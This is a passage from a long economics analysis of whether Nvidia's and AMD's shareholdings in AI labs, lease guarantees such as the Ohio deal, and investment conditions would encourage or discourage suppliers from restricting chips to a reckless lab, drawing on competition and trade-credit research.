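If demand fell just as that capacity arrived, withholding chips would become very expensive. Nvidia had $390 billion of supply commitments in October 2026. A supplier with a 75% margin loses 75% of the price of an unsold chip only if it avoids the cost of making it. If it has already paid for the parts and can't use them elsewhere, it loses nearly the full price.

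### Would the supplier favour the lab it partly owns?

For decades, competition economists have studied suppliers that own part of a buyer. They worry about high prices and about foreclosure, in which a supplier withholds goods from the buyer's competitors. They don't consider accidents, so their results need some adapting to apply to AI safety.

In David Flath's 1989 model, as Hunold and Schlütter summarise it, a supplier with no competitors charges a fixed price per unit and holds shares in a buyer it does not control. Raising the price reduces the buyer's profit, and the supplier bears part of that loss through its shares. It therefore charges less than it would if it held no shares, so the buyer orders more and consumers pay less.

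A competition authority would welcome that, but someone worried about a reckless lab would not, because the shareholding makes the supplier more generous to the customer it might need to restrain. Flath's result also depends heavily on its assumptions. Hunold and Schlütter find that part-ownership can raise prices instead when the supplier charges a fixed fee as well as a price per unit. Nvidia's deals combine chip sales with share purchases and credit support, so we can't tell from Flath's model whether the shareholdings make chips cheaper for labs. The model also assumes that the supplier can make as many units as buyers order, which Nvidia currently can't.

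AMD's arrangement with OpenAI runs in the opposite direction, because OpenAI can earn shares in AMD. In 2006, Patrick Greenlee and Alexander Raskovich modelled buyers that hold passive stakes in their supplier. They found no effect on consumer prices when the supplier has no competitors and charges by the unit, because the supplier raises its price to offset what buyers get back through their shares. AMD does have competitors, and for that case *Passive Vertical Integration and Strategic Delegation* (Hunold and Stahl, 2016) finds that passive stakes raise consumer prices. Neither result gives AMD a reason to be lenient with OpenAI, because s in the cost formula is zero for AMD.

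*Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure* (Levy, Spiegel and Gilo, 2018) is the work closest to the charge of favouritism against Nvidia. In its model, two competing firms buy inputs from several suppliers, and each firm earns more when it has more inputs and its rival has fewer. One supplier buys a stake in one of the firms and then decides, publicly and irreversibly, whether to keep supplying the other. If it stops, it bears the whole loss of those sales but shares the gain with the favoured firm's other owners. Levy and colleagues find that cutting off the rival is unprofitable for the supplier when many small shareholders own the favoured firm, but may be profitable when that firm has a controlling shareholder with a large stake.

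The invented figures show why a small stake is a weak motive for refusing a customer in such a model. A supplier that refuses to sell $5 billion of chips to a rival lab, and can't resell them, loses $3.75 billion. With a 4% stake in the favoured lab, it recovers that loss only if the lab's value rises by about $94 billion, or 12%. But Levy and colleagues don't include a chip shortage in their model, and in a shortage the supplier loses less by refusing. If it can sell 90% of the chips elsewhere, perhaps to the favoured lab itself, that lab's value needs to rise by only about $9.4 billion, or just over 1%.

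Allensworth's worry about OpenAI's competitors is therefore more justified while chips are scarce than the standard theory suggests. A supplier in that position could be strict with the labs it has no shares in, convince itself that safety was the reason, and profit from the result.

Yossi Spiegel's 2013 model allows for a slower effect, in which ownership links between the supplier and one buyer change how much the buyers invest in the quality of their products. A lab that expected to be last in the queue for chips might invest less, even if the supplier never refused an order. Levy and colleagues report that, in Spiegel's model, part-ownership can make foreclosure a bigger or smaller problem than a full merger would.

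Most of the real-world evidence comes from industries unlike AI, and much of it concerns companies that control the business they favour. Levy and colleagues cite several studies in which cable television operators tended to carry channels they had ties to and exclude others. They also cite contrary evidence from a study of a railway takeover. In a 2018 study of American television, described by Hunold and Schlütter, Crawford and colleagues estimated that one part of an integrated company gave its sister business's profits only 79% of the weight it gave its own. If managers discount the profits of a business their company owns outright, they may also give a 4% stake less than 4% of the weight, and the formula would overstate the stake's influence on them. They might give more weight to a famous investment that their chief executive has praised in public.

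### What a part-owner gains by preventing an accident

Restricting a lab can also save the supplier money if it prevents an accident that would have damaged the lab. If an accident would halve the value of the invented $800 billion lab, a supplier that owns 4% would lose $16 billion. If chips are sold out, the restriction costs the supplier only the $1.6 billion on its shares. The supplier then gains overall if the restriction lowers the chance of the accident by more than ten percentage points, since 10% of $16 billion is $1.6 billion.

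The size of the stake doesn't change that threshold. An owner of 1% would lose $0.4 billion from the restriction and $4 billion from the accident, so it would also need the restriction to cut the probability of an accident by ten percentage points, as would an owner of the entire lab. When chips are sold out, a part-owner therefore gains from restricting the lab only if the lab's other shareholders gain too.

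That calculation leaves out people who own no shares. Suppose the same accident would also do $2 trillion of damage to outsiders, none of which the lab has to pay for, and the restriction lowers its probability by five points. On average, the restriction then saves the lab $20 billion and everyone else $100 billion. It costs the lab $40 billion, some of which goes to competitors. The public would be much better off with the restriction, but the 4% owner would save $0.8 billion and lose $1.6 billion, a net loss of $0.8 billion.

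A supplier with no shares in the lab would neither gain nor lose in this case, so a modest concern for the public or its own reputation would be enough to make it act. A part-owner would act only if such concerns outweighed a loss of $0.8 billion.

The stake does help if the restriction makes an accident much less likely. If it lowered the chance by fifteen percentage points, the 4% owner would save $2.4 billion at a cost of $1.6 billion, giving it a financial reason to step in that an ordinary seller would lack. But the lab's other shareholders would benefit too, so the supplier is needed only if the lab's managers are ignoring their shareholders' interests. This is plausible, since managers in a race may underestimate the danger or care more about being first than about the share price, and a founder with enough votes can overrule everyone else. Even then, the stake gives the supplier a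 reason to act only on risks that are bad for the lab as a business.

Making labs pay for the harm they cause would narrow the gap between the owners' losses and the public's, but a company can't pay out more than it has, and shareholders usually can't lose more than their shares. The 4% owner therefore loses at most $32 billion whether the accident does $1 trillion of damage or $10 trillion, and the fraction of the damage that owners bear shrinks as the damage grows.

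Nvidia has another reason to fear an accident, unrelated to its shareholdings. If one lab caused a disaster, governments might limit large training runs everywhere, and Nvidia would sell less to all its customers. At a 75% gross margin, a 10% fall in its $424 billion of annual sales would cost it about $32 billion of gross profit in a single year, as much as losing the entire hypothetical stake.

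Giving a chipmaker influence over the lab would not necessarily help, because the lab's managers may then give weight to the chipmaker's profit. Hunold and Schlütter separate an owner's share of a company's profits from its influence over decisions, and assume that managers weight each shareholder's interests by its influence. If a supplier has 20% of a buyer's shares and 20% of the influence, the buyer's managers value a dollar of the supplier's own profit at about 24 cents of the buyer's profit. With 4% of each, the figure is about 4 cents.

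The lab's managers would therefore lean slightly towards whatever made the supplier richer, which in most cases means buying more chips. They would lean towards more testing or a slower release only where the supplier's profit depended on it.

### Would an owner of several labs want them all to slow down?

An investor with shares in competing companies gains little when one of them takes business from another. Economists call such shareholding common ownership, and some have found signs that it weakens competition. Hunold and Schlütter cite a study by José Azar and colleagues in which US banks with shared owners, or with shares in one another, tended to charge higher prices. They also cite a finding by Miguel Antón and colleagues that managers' pay in industries with common owners depends more on the industry's performance and less on their own company's. Both findings are correlations, and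 they concern prices and pay rather than safety.

The same reasoning could still favour restraint in AI. Labs spend heavily and rush releases partly to keep ahead of one another. An investor who owned part of each lab would lose at one much of what it gained at another, so it might prefer them all to spend less and test more. An accident at one lab could also frighten customers away from the others.

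The effect on the accident threshold can be sizeable. Add two more $800 billion labs to the invented example, with the supplier owning 4% of each, and suppose that an accident at the first lab takes a tenth off the value of the other two. The supplier's loss from the accident rises from $16 billion to $22.4 billion. If the restriction still costs it $1.6 billion, it now needs to lower the chance of an accident by only about seven points instead of ten. (If customers fled to the other two labs instead, the supplier would recover some of its loss and need a bigger reduction.)

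That might be most of the effect for a pension fund with shares in every lab. A chip supplier is different because much of what the labs would save by slowing down is money they would have spent on its chips. For each dollar the labs stop spending with it, the supplier with a 4% stake gains at most 4 cents through its shares and loses 75 cents of margin if the chips go unsold. It would then have to own 75% of the labs to break even. If other buyers took 90% of the chips, it would still lose 7.5 cents to gain at most 4, and it would break even only if they took about 95%.

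A resale share that high is much harder to reach when every lab slows down together. Kress estimated that the major labs would contribute about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). Data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October, so the labs' part was around $16 billion, or $65 billion over a year at the same rate. Nvidia's $106 billion of unmet demand could cover that amount, but some of that demand comes from the labs themselves and from cloud companies that expect to rent to them, and it would disappear if all the labs slowed down.

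At a 75% margin, $65 billion of annual sales brings in about $48 billion of gross profit. Nvidia's announced investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI total at most $42 billion. The shares may be worth more than that by now, but a slowdown would have to raise their value greatly to make up for even one lost year of sales to the labs. A slowdown could just as easily lower their value, because investors have priced the labs for rapid growth.

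Nvidia's own account of its business supports this. In its results for the quarter to July, Nvidia (2026) said that a year earlier a single lab had been driving the construction of AI data centres, and it attributed the latest acceleration partly to "multiple frontier labs scaling in parallel", with each additional lab being another large buyer.

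## How guaranteeing a customer's leases ties the supplier to it

Unlike a shareholder, a guarantor gains nothing when a lab does better than expected. At best, the lab pays its own rent and the guarantor owes nothing.

Suppose the invented lab, worth $800 billion, is deciding whether to release a model before it finishes testing. An early release has a 90% chance of adding $100 billion to the lab's value and a 10% chance of bankrupting the lab. On average the lab's owners gain $10 billion, so a supplier with 4% of the shares gains $0.4 billion and has a reason to approve. Another supplier holds no shares but has guaranteed the lab's leases, and would owe $30 billion if the lab went bankrupt. This supplier gains nothing if the release succeeds, and the risk of bankruptcy costs it $3 billion on average, so it should want the lab to finish testing.

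This is the best argument that a guarantee helps safety. But even a guarantor that wants the lab to be careful may not want to withhold chips from it, since that would make a default more likely.

### The Ohio guarantee, step by step

Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's leases in Ohio, capped at $105 billion, is the largest example. Nvidia has published a redacted template of the contract. SB Energy, the developer, will own the campus, and an OpenAI affiliate will rent it in nine phases, each under a 20-year lease.

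If the OpenAI affiliate stops paying in 2030, SB Energy has to tell Nvidia, which may pay on the affiliate's behalf to keep the lease in force. If nobody pays in time, or the affiliate becomes insolvent, and SB Energy intends to end the lease, Nvidia has to choose what happens next. It can take over the lease or name another company to do so. It can have SB Energy look for a new tenant or put the site up for sale. It can also let the lease end, or put off the decision for up to a year while it covers some of the costs.

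If OpenAI fails to pay, the amount Nvidia owes depends partly on what the site is worth to somebody else. Dina (2026) compares the arrangement to a car lease with a residual value guarantee, in which a third party promises that the car will keep a certain value and covers any shortfall. The article's headline, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, slightly overstates the distinction, because OpenAI's failure to pay triggers the guarantee, and Nvidia describes it as covering "defined portions of lease and power payments".

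Several terms reduce what Nvidia might have to pay. SB Energy has to use up the tenant's security deposit first, and it has to pursue the tenant's insurance and the tenant's parent company, which has also guaranteed the rent. Nvidia's maximum exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. Dina reports that OpenAI has agreed to repay anything Nvidia pays out, but Nvidia says only that OpenAI will reimburse "certain losses" and that Nvidia may not recover them promptly or in full. If OpenAI had just defaulted on its rent, it would be unlikely to have billions of dollars to repay Nvidia.

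The guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating (Nvidia redacted the required level) or if a bank with a good enough rating replaces Nvidia as guarantor. Otherwise it lasts for the 20 years of the lease.

In return, the site will use only Nvidia's systems for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. It is unclear whether this exclusivity would continue if a credit rating ended the guarantee, because Nvidia blacked out part of that clause. If it did continue, Nvidia would remain the exclusive supplier without the risk of having to pay under the guarantee. Nvidia is also taking a stake in SB Energy, according to Dina, so it will partly own the landlord it has promised to compensate. The published text contains no safety condition.

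Exclusivity gives Nvidia some of the upside that an ordinary guarantor lacks. At about $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt, filling the site's 4.25 gigawatts once would bring in $170 billion. At a 75% margin, the gross profit would be nearly $128 billion, more than Nvidia's maximum liability under the guarantee. Kress has said that the site could support several rounds of upgrades over 20 years, SiliconANGLE reported. Nvidia could have sold many of those chips to other customers, so the guarantee accounts for only part of the profit. Still, Nvidia's reward depends on the tenant continuing to buy chips, which it can do without being careful.

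The exclusivity would also make a refusal to supply OpenAI unusually harsh. OpenAI could not simply fill the Ohio buildings with AMD's chips, so it might have to pay rent on empty ones. That would put real pressure on OpenAI, but it would also be a quick way to cause the default that Nvidia has promised to cover. (OpenAI would presumably argue that Nvidia can't refuse to sell and still insist on exclusivity.)

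### Adding the guarantee to the cost of a restriction

The formula for what a restriction costs a part-owner needs one more term:

C = m(1 − r)ΔS + sΔV − Σ sⱼΔVⱼ + ΔpL

Δp is the increase in the chance that the lab defaults, and L is the amount the supplier expects to pay if it does. The table uses the same invented lab and assumes the supplier would pay $30 billion if the landlord could find another tenant on worse terms, and $80 billion if hardly anyone wanted the buildings.

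| Added chance of default | Cost if a default means paying $30 billion | Cost if a default means paying $80 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $0.15 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 2 points | $0.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 20 points | $6 billion | $16 billion |

Delaying a $5 billion order would probably raise an $800 billion lab's risk of default by less than half a percentage point. The guarantee would then add about $0.15 billion to the supplier's cost of the delay, much less than the $1.6 billion it loses on its 4% stake. Cutting the lab off entirely might raise the risk by 20 percentage points, and the guarantee alone would make that cost the supplier billions.

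How much Nvidia can expect to pay under a guarantee depends on the market for data centres. Kress told analysts in August that Nvidia's risk was limited and its platform "fungible", meaning that other customers could use the equipment if one partner changed its plans (Fortune, 2026). That is plausible while computing is scarce. If OpenAI alone got into trouble, other labs and cloud companies would compete for a finished site with its own power supply, and the new tenant would probably have to use Nvidia's systems too.

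If every lab slowed down at once, few companies would want the site, and Nvidia's payments under the guarantee would approach the cap. Nvidia would also lose sales, since Kress expected AI labs to contribute about a quarter of its business the following year, according to Fortune. The guarantee therefore gives Nvidia another reason to oppose an industry-wide slowdown, but it adds little to what a mild restriction on one lab would cost the company.

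A guarantor also has more to gain than a shareholder from preventing an accident. In the earlier example, an accident halved the lab's value and cost the 4% owner $16 billion. Suppose the value halves because the accident gives the lab a 50% chance of bankruptcy. Suppose also that governments respond by limiting large training runs, so that the supplier would have to pay $60 billion on its guarantee if the lab went bankrupt. The guarantee then adds $30 billion on average to the supplier's loss, for a total of $46 billion.

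If chips are sold out, delaying the order costs the supplier $1.6 billion on the shares and $0.15 billion on the guarantee. The supplier still gains overall if the delay lowers the chance of an accident by about four percentage points, whereas a supplier with only the shares needed a reduction of ten points. This assumes that an accident threatens the lab's survival far more than a delay does. That assumption is doubtful for a complete cut-off, which might itself bankrupt the lab. A guarantor therefore has a reason to favour delays and audits, and to avoid the complete cut-off that Huang said he would impose.

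The Ohio cap is large, but Nvidia could afford it. The company took in more than that in the quarter to October 2026 alone, and it probably would not have to pay the full amount at once, because the phases begin at different times. Fear of the bill might make Nvidia hesitate, but it would still have a choice.

### Bargaining power before and after signing

Nvidia's bargaining power over OpenAI was greatest just before Nvidia signed the guarantee. In the published template, the landlord agrees to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia provides its guarantee, so OpenAI couldn't get the site on those terms without Nvidia. Nvidia had not yet promised anything, and that was the time for it to ask for outside audits of OpenAI's models if it wanted them.

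Nvidia made its promise to SB Energy rather than to OpenAI, so it can't withdraw if OpenAI behaves badly. It would have struggled to negotiate a right to do so. Landlords pay for construction by borrowing against such guarantees, and lenders wouldn't rely on one that lapsed whenever the tenant failed a safety audit. A safety condition would have to be in a separate agreement between Nvidia and OpenAI, with some other penalty for breaking it. The template refers to a separate letter agreement, but Nvidia blacked out the other company's name and has not published the terms.

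Kress said in November that Nvidia's guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reported that Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by that date. The conditions protect Nvidia from paying for a site that nobody builds, but they don't let it withdraw if it comes to distrust the tenant.

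From 2028, as the buildings fill up, some of the bargaining power should shift to OpenAI. If OpenAI says a restriction would leave it unable to pay the rent, Nvidia has to take that seriously, because it would share the cost. This threat weakens as OpenAI pays its rent and Nvidia's exposure falls. If OpenAI gets its credit rating, Nvidia will no longer have to worry about paying under the guarantee, and OpenAI will no longer need Nvidia's credit.

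Nvidia keeps some influence during the lease. OpenAI and SB Energy need its written consent to change the lease or the power contracts, and over 20 years they will surely want to change something. Nvidia could ask for a safety commitment in exchange for its consent, but only when they wanted a change. Its powers are much greater after a default, when it can decide whether to rescue the tenant or choose a new one, but by then the lab is already failing.

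Nvidia has a better opportunity to influence OpenAI through its option to support the second half of the site, about 3.8 gigawatts. It has not yet committed to this half, just as it had not committed to the first half before August 2026, so it could make its support depend on how OpenAI behaves in the meantime.

If OpenAI refused the condition and found another backer, Nvidia could lose the exclusive right to equip the second half, worth about $152 billion in revenue at $40 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI could also wait until its own credit was good enough to do without a backer. The option therefore gives Nvidia the most leverage while OpenAI still needs help with borrowing and other customers want the chips.

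### AI cloud companies and used chips

Nvidia's guarantees for AI cloud companies are smaller and shorter. By July 2026 it had guaranteed $3.5 billion of their rent, and its exposure falls as the companies pay their landlords over five to seven years. The companies had also set aside $712 million, about a fifth of the guaranteed amount, to cover part of any loss. Nvidia classes these guarantees as credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether somebody defaults) and considered their value insignificant, which suggests it thought defaults unlikely.

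The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a much larger figure than $3.5 billion. The $170 billion is close to the sum of the $118 billion of guarantees, the $36 billion that Nvidia had promised for unrented capacity as of July, and the $20 billion of leases it plans to pass on, so it probably includes the Ohio guarantee, which supports a lab rather than a cloud company. Without Ohio, more than $65 billion remains. The Information also reported that some of the cloud companies Nvidia backs had come under pressure.

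These guarantees could affect safety even though the cloud companies do not train leading models. Suppose a lab provides half of a cloud company's income, and the cloud company considers cutting the lab off after a serious incident. If it drops the lab and can't find another customer, it may be unable to pay its landlord, who will turn to Nvidia for the rent. Nvidia therefore has a reason to want the cloud company to keep the lab as a customer, even if Nvidia owns none of the lab's shares.

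Nvidia's promise to pay for unrented capacity could instead make it easier for the cloud company to turn away a reckless lab. Nvidia would pay for the capacity the lab would have rented, though it could use some of it for its own research. This works only if the promise covers capacity that the cloud company leaves empty by choice, and Nvidia has not published enough of the terms to tell whether it does.

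Suppliers can also guarantee the value of the chips. In August 2026 Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with large investors who aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Nvidia may choose to offer "limited residual-value support" for part of some projects, but has not said whether this would cover chips, buildings or both.

For example, a supplier might promise a lender that $10 billion of chips will still be worth $3 billion after four years. If they sell for only $1.8 billion, the supplier pays the other $1.2 billion. Withholding new chips from one lab would not hurt the supplier much, because the lab might buy used ones instead and push their price up. A slowdown across the industry would be costly, because labs would need fewer chips of any age and some would sell theirs, pushing resale prices down.

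### The Federal Reserve's warning

Other companies have made similar promises on a much larger scale. The US Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 gave data-centre financing its own section for the first time. As Lichtenberg reports, it counted more than $1 trillion of leases that seven large technology companies had signed but had not yet begun. It also counted more than $2 trillion of residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer has to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees would be about 4% of the combined total.

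The Fed added up the largest possible payments without discounting distant ones, and warned that the total is not directly comparable with debt. It is concerned about the credit side of circular financing, in which a strong company's promise lets a weaker one borrow and the risk spreads to the lenders. Bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the technology companies, developers, utilities and private lenders involved. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that sell-offs could be worse because it is hard to know where the risk lies.

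The Fed was examining financial stability, but its findings also matter to a supplier that is thinking of cutting off a large lab. If the lab then defaulted, landlords, lenders and insurers could all lose money. The supplier could expect them to object, and they might blame it for a wider panic. The same creditors would also lose money if an accident closed the lab, so they have a reason to want it run carefully. But to act on that reason they would need to be able to tell how dangerous the lab is, and Barr's point is that investors often can't see even the financial risk.

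### What research on trade credit suggests

Economists have long asked why a supplier would finance a customer that banks consider too risky. Most of their work concerns trade credit, in which the seller delivers goods now and lets the buyer pay later.

In *Trade Credit: Theories and Evidence* (1997), Mitchell Petersen and Raghuram Rajan found that small American businesses relied more on credit from their suppliers when they had trouble borrowing from banks. Petersen and Rajan argued that a supplier knows its customer's business well, can resell goods it takes back, and has an implicit equity stake in the customer because it expects to profit from years of future sales. In their data, sellers with better access to credit and higher profit margins, both of which Nvidia has, offered more trade credit.

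The implicit stake has a large effect when a customer would be hard to replace. Under this theory, Nvidia therefore has less reason to protect any one lab during a shortage, when others would buy the chips, than during a glut. The theory may better explain why Nvidia supports labs and cloud companies as a group, since together they create demand that it expects to need later.

Mike Burkart and Tore Ellingsen's *In-Kind Finance* (2004) offers a different explanation. A borrower can spend cash on almost anything, but goods are harder to misuse, so a supplier can safely extend credit where a bank would hesitate. The Ohio guarantee resembles credit in goods more than Nvidia's purchase of OpenAI shares does. OpenAI can spend the $30 billion on salaries or another company's chips, while the guarantee can only help it rent one site, which it has to fill with Nvidia's systems. Nvidia can therefore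 be fairly sure how OpenAI will use its support, but it can learn little from the chips' location about how safely OpenAI trains models on them.

Vicente Cuñat's *Trade Credit: Suppliers as Debt Collectors and Insurance Providers* (2007) is the paper most relevant to leverage. In Cuñat's model, a supplier can collect debts that a bank can't, because it can threaten to stop delivering goods the customer needs and can't easily buy elsewhere. The supplier also helps a good customer through a temporary shortage of cash, to avoid losing its future business. Cuñat found support for this in data on British companies, which took more credit from suppliers when they ran short of cash. Suppliers can misjudge which customers will recover, as Lucent did with its loans to telecoms companies around 2000.

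Both parts of Cuñat's account could apply to a chipmaker and a lab. Nvidia's chips are hard to replace, so a lab would take a threat to stop deliveries seriously, and Nvidia also has reasons to be patient with a lab in difficulty. But most trade credit lasts for weeks or months, while the Ohio leases last for 20 years. Small businesses buying ordinary goods are also a poor guide to a handful of labs that depend on one chipmaker.

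A bigger difference is the purpose of the threat. A supplier that stops deliveries over an unpaid bill is trying to get its money back, and the customer can end the dispute by paying. If the supplier stopped deliveries over safety, it would be turning away a customer that has paid every bill, and it would risk its own money if it had guaranteed that customer's rent.

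## What suppliers have asked for in return for their money

Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google have all tied money or shares to what a customer does. The known conditions concern how much the customer buys, how quickly it builds and how well its business grows.

| Deal | What has to happen | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI, September 2025 (since replaced) | OpenAI brings each gigawatt of Nvidia systems into use | Up to $100 billion of investment, in steps |
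| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI buys up to 6 gigawatts of chips and meets other milestones; AMD's share price reaches set targets | Up to 160 million AMD shares |
| AMD and Meta, February 2026 | Meta buys up to 6 gigawatts, on similar terms | Up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Nvidia and AI cloud companies, from mid-2026 | The cloud company buys Nvidia systems | Nvidia's promise to rent capacity that others don't |
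| Amazon and OpenAI, February 2026 | Reportedly, OpenAI goes public or reaches a technical goal | $35 billion on top of the first $15 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic, April 2026 | Reportedly, Anthropic reaches commercial milestones | Up to $20 billion on top of the first $5 billion |
| Google and Anthropic, April 2026 | Reportedly, Anthropic meets performance targets | Up to $30 billion on top of the first $10 billion |

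### Nvidia's payments by the gigawatt

The simplest condition was in the letter of intent that Nvidia and OpenAI signed in 2025, under which Nvidia intended to invest $100 billion "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed" (OpenAI, 2025). Nvidia (2025) expected the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026. Spread evenly over ten gigawatts, the investment would have been $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia now expects about $40 billion of revenue from each gigawatt, so it would have invested roughly a quarter of that revenue back in OpenAI.

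OpenAI also agreed to treat Nvidia as a "preferred" partner for computing and networking, Nuclear Engineering International reported, and the companies planned to adapt their products to each other. The arrangement was far from exclusive, and OpenAI announced its deal with AMD two weeks later.

An investor that pays in stages can gain influence by holding back the next payment. But this letter rewarded speed. If OpenAI had delayed a data centre by six months to test a model for longer, it would have waited six months longer for Nvidia's next $10 billion.

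It is unclear whether the $30 billion share purchase that replaced the letter depends on anything similar. In its July 2026 accounts, Nvidia described its remaining commitments to buy shares in labs and other private companies as "subject to certain contingencies", which it did not name.

### AMD's warrants

To collect all its AMD shares, OpenAI has to buy six gigawatts of chips, and AMD's share price has to reach $600. OpenAI says it also has to achieve the technical and commercial milestones needed to run AMD's chips at scale. AMD announced the same terms but did not specify the milestones.

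AMD's shares traded at about $165 just before the announcement, according to figures from RTÉ, so the last share-price target was more than three and a half times as high. To reach it, AMD needs to do well with other customers as well as OpenAI, which gives OpenAI a reason to help make AMD's chips and software a serious alternative to Nvidia's.

AMD's agreement with Meta counts chips that another company buys on Meta's behalf only if they are for Meta's "sole benefit", according to the filing, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces. AMD and Meta have therefore agreed to track chips through an intermediary to the company that uses them. A safety condition on a lab that rents its computing would need the same kind of tracking, and AMD's lawyers have evidently found a way to write that requirement into a contract.

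The two companies would find it harder to agree on whether the lab had tested a model properly than on a number of gigawatts or a share price. They could argue about the testing for months, so a contract would need to name an auditor and a standard.

### Nvidia's agreements with AI cloud companies

Nvidia introduced a new kind of agreement in the quarter to July 2026. An AI cloud company buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia promises to rent computing capacity from it, typically for six years. The cloud company can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers a better price. Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress as saying that Nvidia books the sale of the systems up front and, if the deal meets certain criteria, also receives part of what other customers pay. Nvidia has not published the criteria.

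Suppose Nvidia has promised a cloud company $60 million a year for a block of computing, and a lab offers $100 million. The cloud company rents the block to the lab. Nvidia no longer has to pay the $60 million and, if its share of the rent is a tenth, receives $10 million a year. If the cloud company later drops the lab over a safety incident and nobody else wants the block, Nvidia is $70 million a year worse off, though it can use the computing for its own research.

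During a shortage, another customer would probably take the block within weeks, so Nvidia would lose little. But the agreement rewards Nvidia for finding a tenant that pays well, whether that tenant is a careful lab or a reckless one.

If a cloud company turned away a reckless lab, Nvidia might not have to cover the capacity left unsold. Elsewhere in its accounts, Nvidia describes its promise as covering capacity that cloud companies "do not successfully sell", and it could argue that this excludes capacity they chose not to sell.

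### Amazon's and Google's later instalments

Amazon and Google each paid less than half of their latest investments in Anthropic upfront. The press reported in April 2026 that Amazon's remaining $20 billion depended on commercial milestones and Google's remaining $30 billion on performance targets. Neither investor has published its targets. If they concern revenue or use of the investor's cloud, Anthropic must grow to receive the money.

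Press reports shortly before the deal said Amazon's remaining $35 billion for OpenAI could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. The final terms may differ. Going public would at least require OpenAI to publish its accounts and describe its main risks to investors. A payment for reaching general intelligence would reward OpenAI for building the kind of system that safety researchers worry about most, whether or not it was safe.

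### Is there a safety condition anywhere?

The published terms of these deals contain no safety condition. This is true of the announcements by OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD, AMD's description of the Meta warrant, Nvidia's account of its cloud agreements, the published template for the Ohio guarantee, and Technopolis News's report of the conditions Kress listed for that guarantee in November 2026.

Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI came closest, because it provided for an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved artificial general intelligence. The panel's verdict affected how long OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft and what technology Microsoft could use. The panel was not asked to judge whether OpenAI could safely release a model, but the agreement shows that an investor and a lab can agree to let outside experts settle a technical question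 when a great deal of money depends on the answer.

Suppliers may have safety conditions that they haven't published. These could be in AMD's technical milestones, Nvidia's unnamed contingencies, the private labs' shareholder agreements or the letter agreement that Nvidia blacked out in the Ohio template. A major unpublished condition seems unlikely, though. If a failed audit could stop a $10 billion payment, a listed supplier would probably have to tell its shareholders, and both the supplier and the lab would have welcomed the publicity. A modest promise, such as telling an investor about serious incidents, could more easily be in a side letter.

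Suppliers can't plausibly call conditions on chip use unworkable. In its accounts, Nvidia mentions US export licences that limit foreign companies' ability to build large GPU clusters and rent them out. The government imposed those conditions, and Nvidia complains about the cost.

### How strong is the supplier's hand?

Whether a supplier could get a customer to accept a safety condition depends on how badly the customer needs that supplier. Who gives shares to whom is one clue to that need. AMD, a weaker chipmaker than Nvidia, promised OpenAI and Meta each about a tenth of its shares in return for large orders. Nvidia pays cash for its shares in OpenAI, while some listed companies have given Nvidia warrants.

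The shortage of GPUs favours Nvidia. Huang said in Nvidia's November 2025 results that cloud GPUs were "sold out" (Nvidia, 2025), and demand still exceeds supply a year later. Rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next financial year, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Nvidia reports that its gross margin was still 74.8% in the quarter to October, so it has made few concessions on price so far.

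Software also ties customers to Nvidia. Programmers have written code for its CUDA platform since 2007, and moving a model to another chip means rewriting and retesting the code that makes it run fast. That work is a serious obstacle for a small company but a manageable expense for a lab that spends tens of billions of dollars on computing.

Leading labs already train their models on chips other than Nvidia's. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it would use up to a million TPUs, and it also trains on Amazon's Trainium chips. The following month Nvidia announced that Anthropic would run and scale on Nvidia infrastructure "for the first time", starting with a gigawatt of capacity, although Anthropic had already listed Nvidia's GPUs among the chips it used. Nvidia has since called its platform the only one that powers every frontier model. Even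 if that is true in some sense, it doesn't show that a lab needs Nvidia, because Anthropic became a leading lab while relying mainly on other companies' chips.

OpenAI has depended on Nvidia more heavily and is working to change that. Besides the six gigawatts from AMD, it announced a plan in October 2025 to install ten gigawatts of chips of its own design, developed with the chip company Broadcom. Together those plans exceed the ten gigawatts in the Nvidia letter, though they are a long way from completion.

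Other chip suppliers would not help a lab much if Nvidia cut it off next month. They also depend on TSMC and the same few memory makers, so during a shortage the lab would have to wait for their chips too. It would also have to move its software. Nvidia could therefore delay a lab by perhaps several quarters. But a lab that expected such treatment would spread its orders among suppliers, so each threat, even one Nvidia didn't carry out, would make the next less effective.

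A lab can replace Nvidia's investment more easily than its credit. Other investors provided about three quarters of the OpenAI funding round that Nvidia joined. If Nvidia had demanded an outside audit in exchange for its $30 billion, OpenAI could have taken less money or looked for another investor. In Ohio, Nvidia guaranteed leases so large that few other companies could or would have guaranteed them.

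AI cloud companies have fewer choices. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter post on The Information's tally of Nvidia's commitments, that lenders typically won't finance these companies' chip purchases in full and that Nvidia's investments help cover the rest. In one week of October 2026, the shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15% to 20%, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%. A company that has to pay that much to borrow will accept many conditions from a backer.

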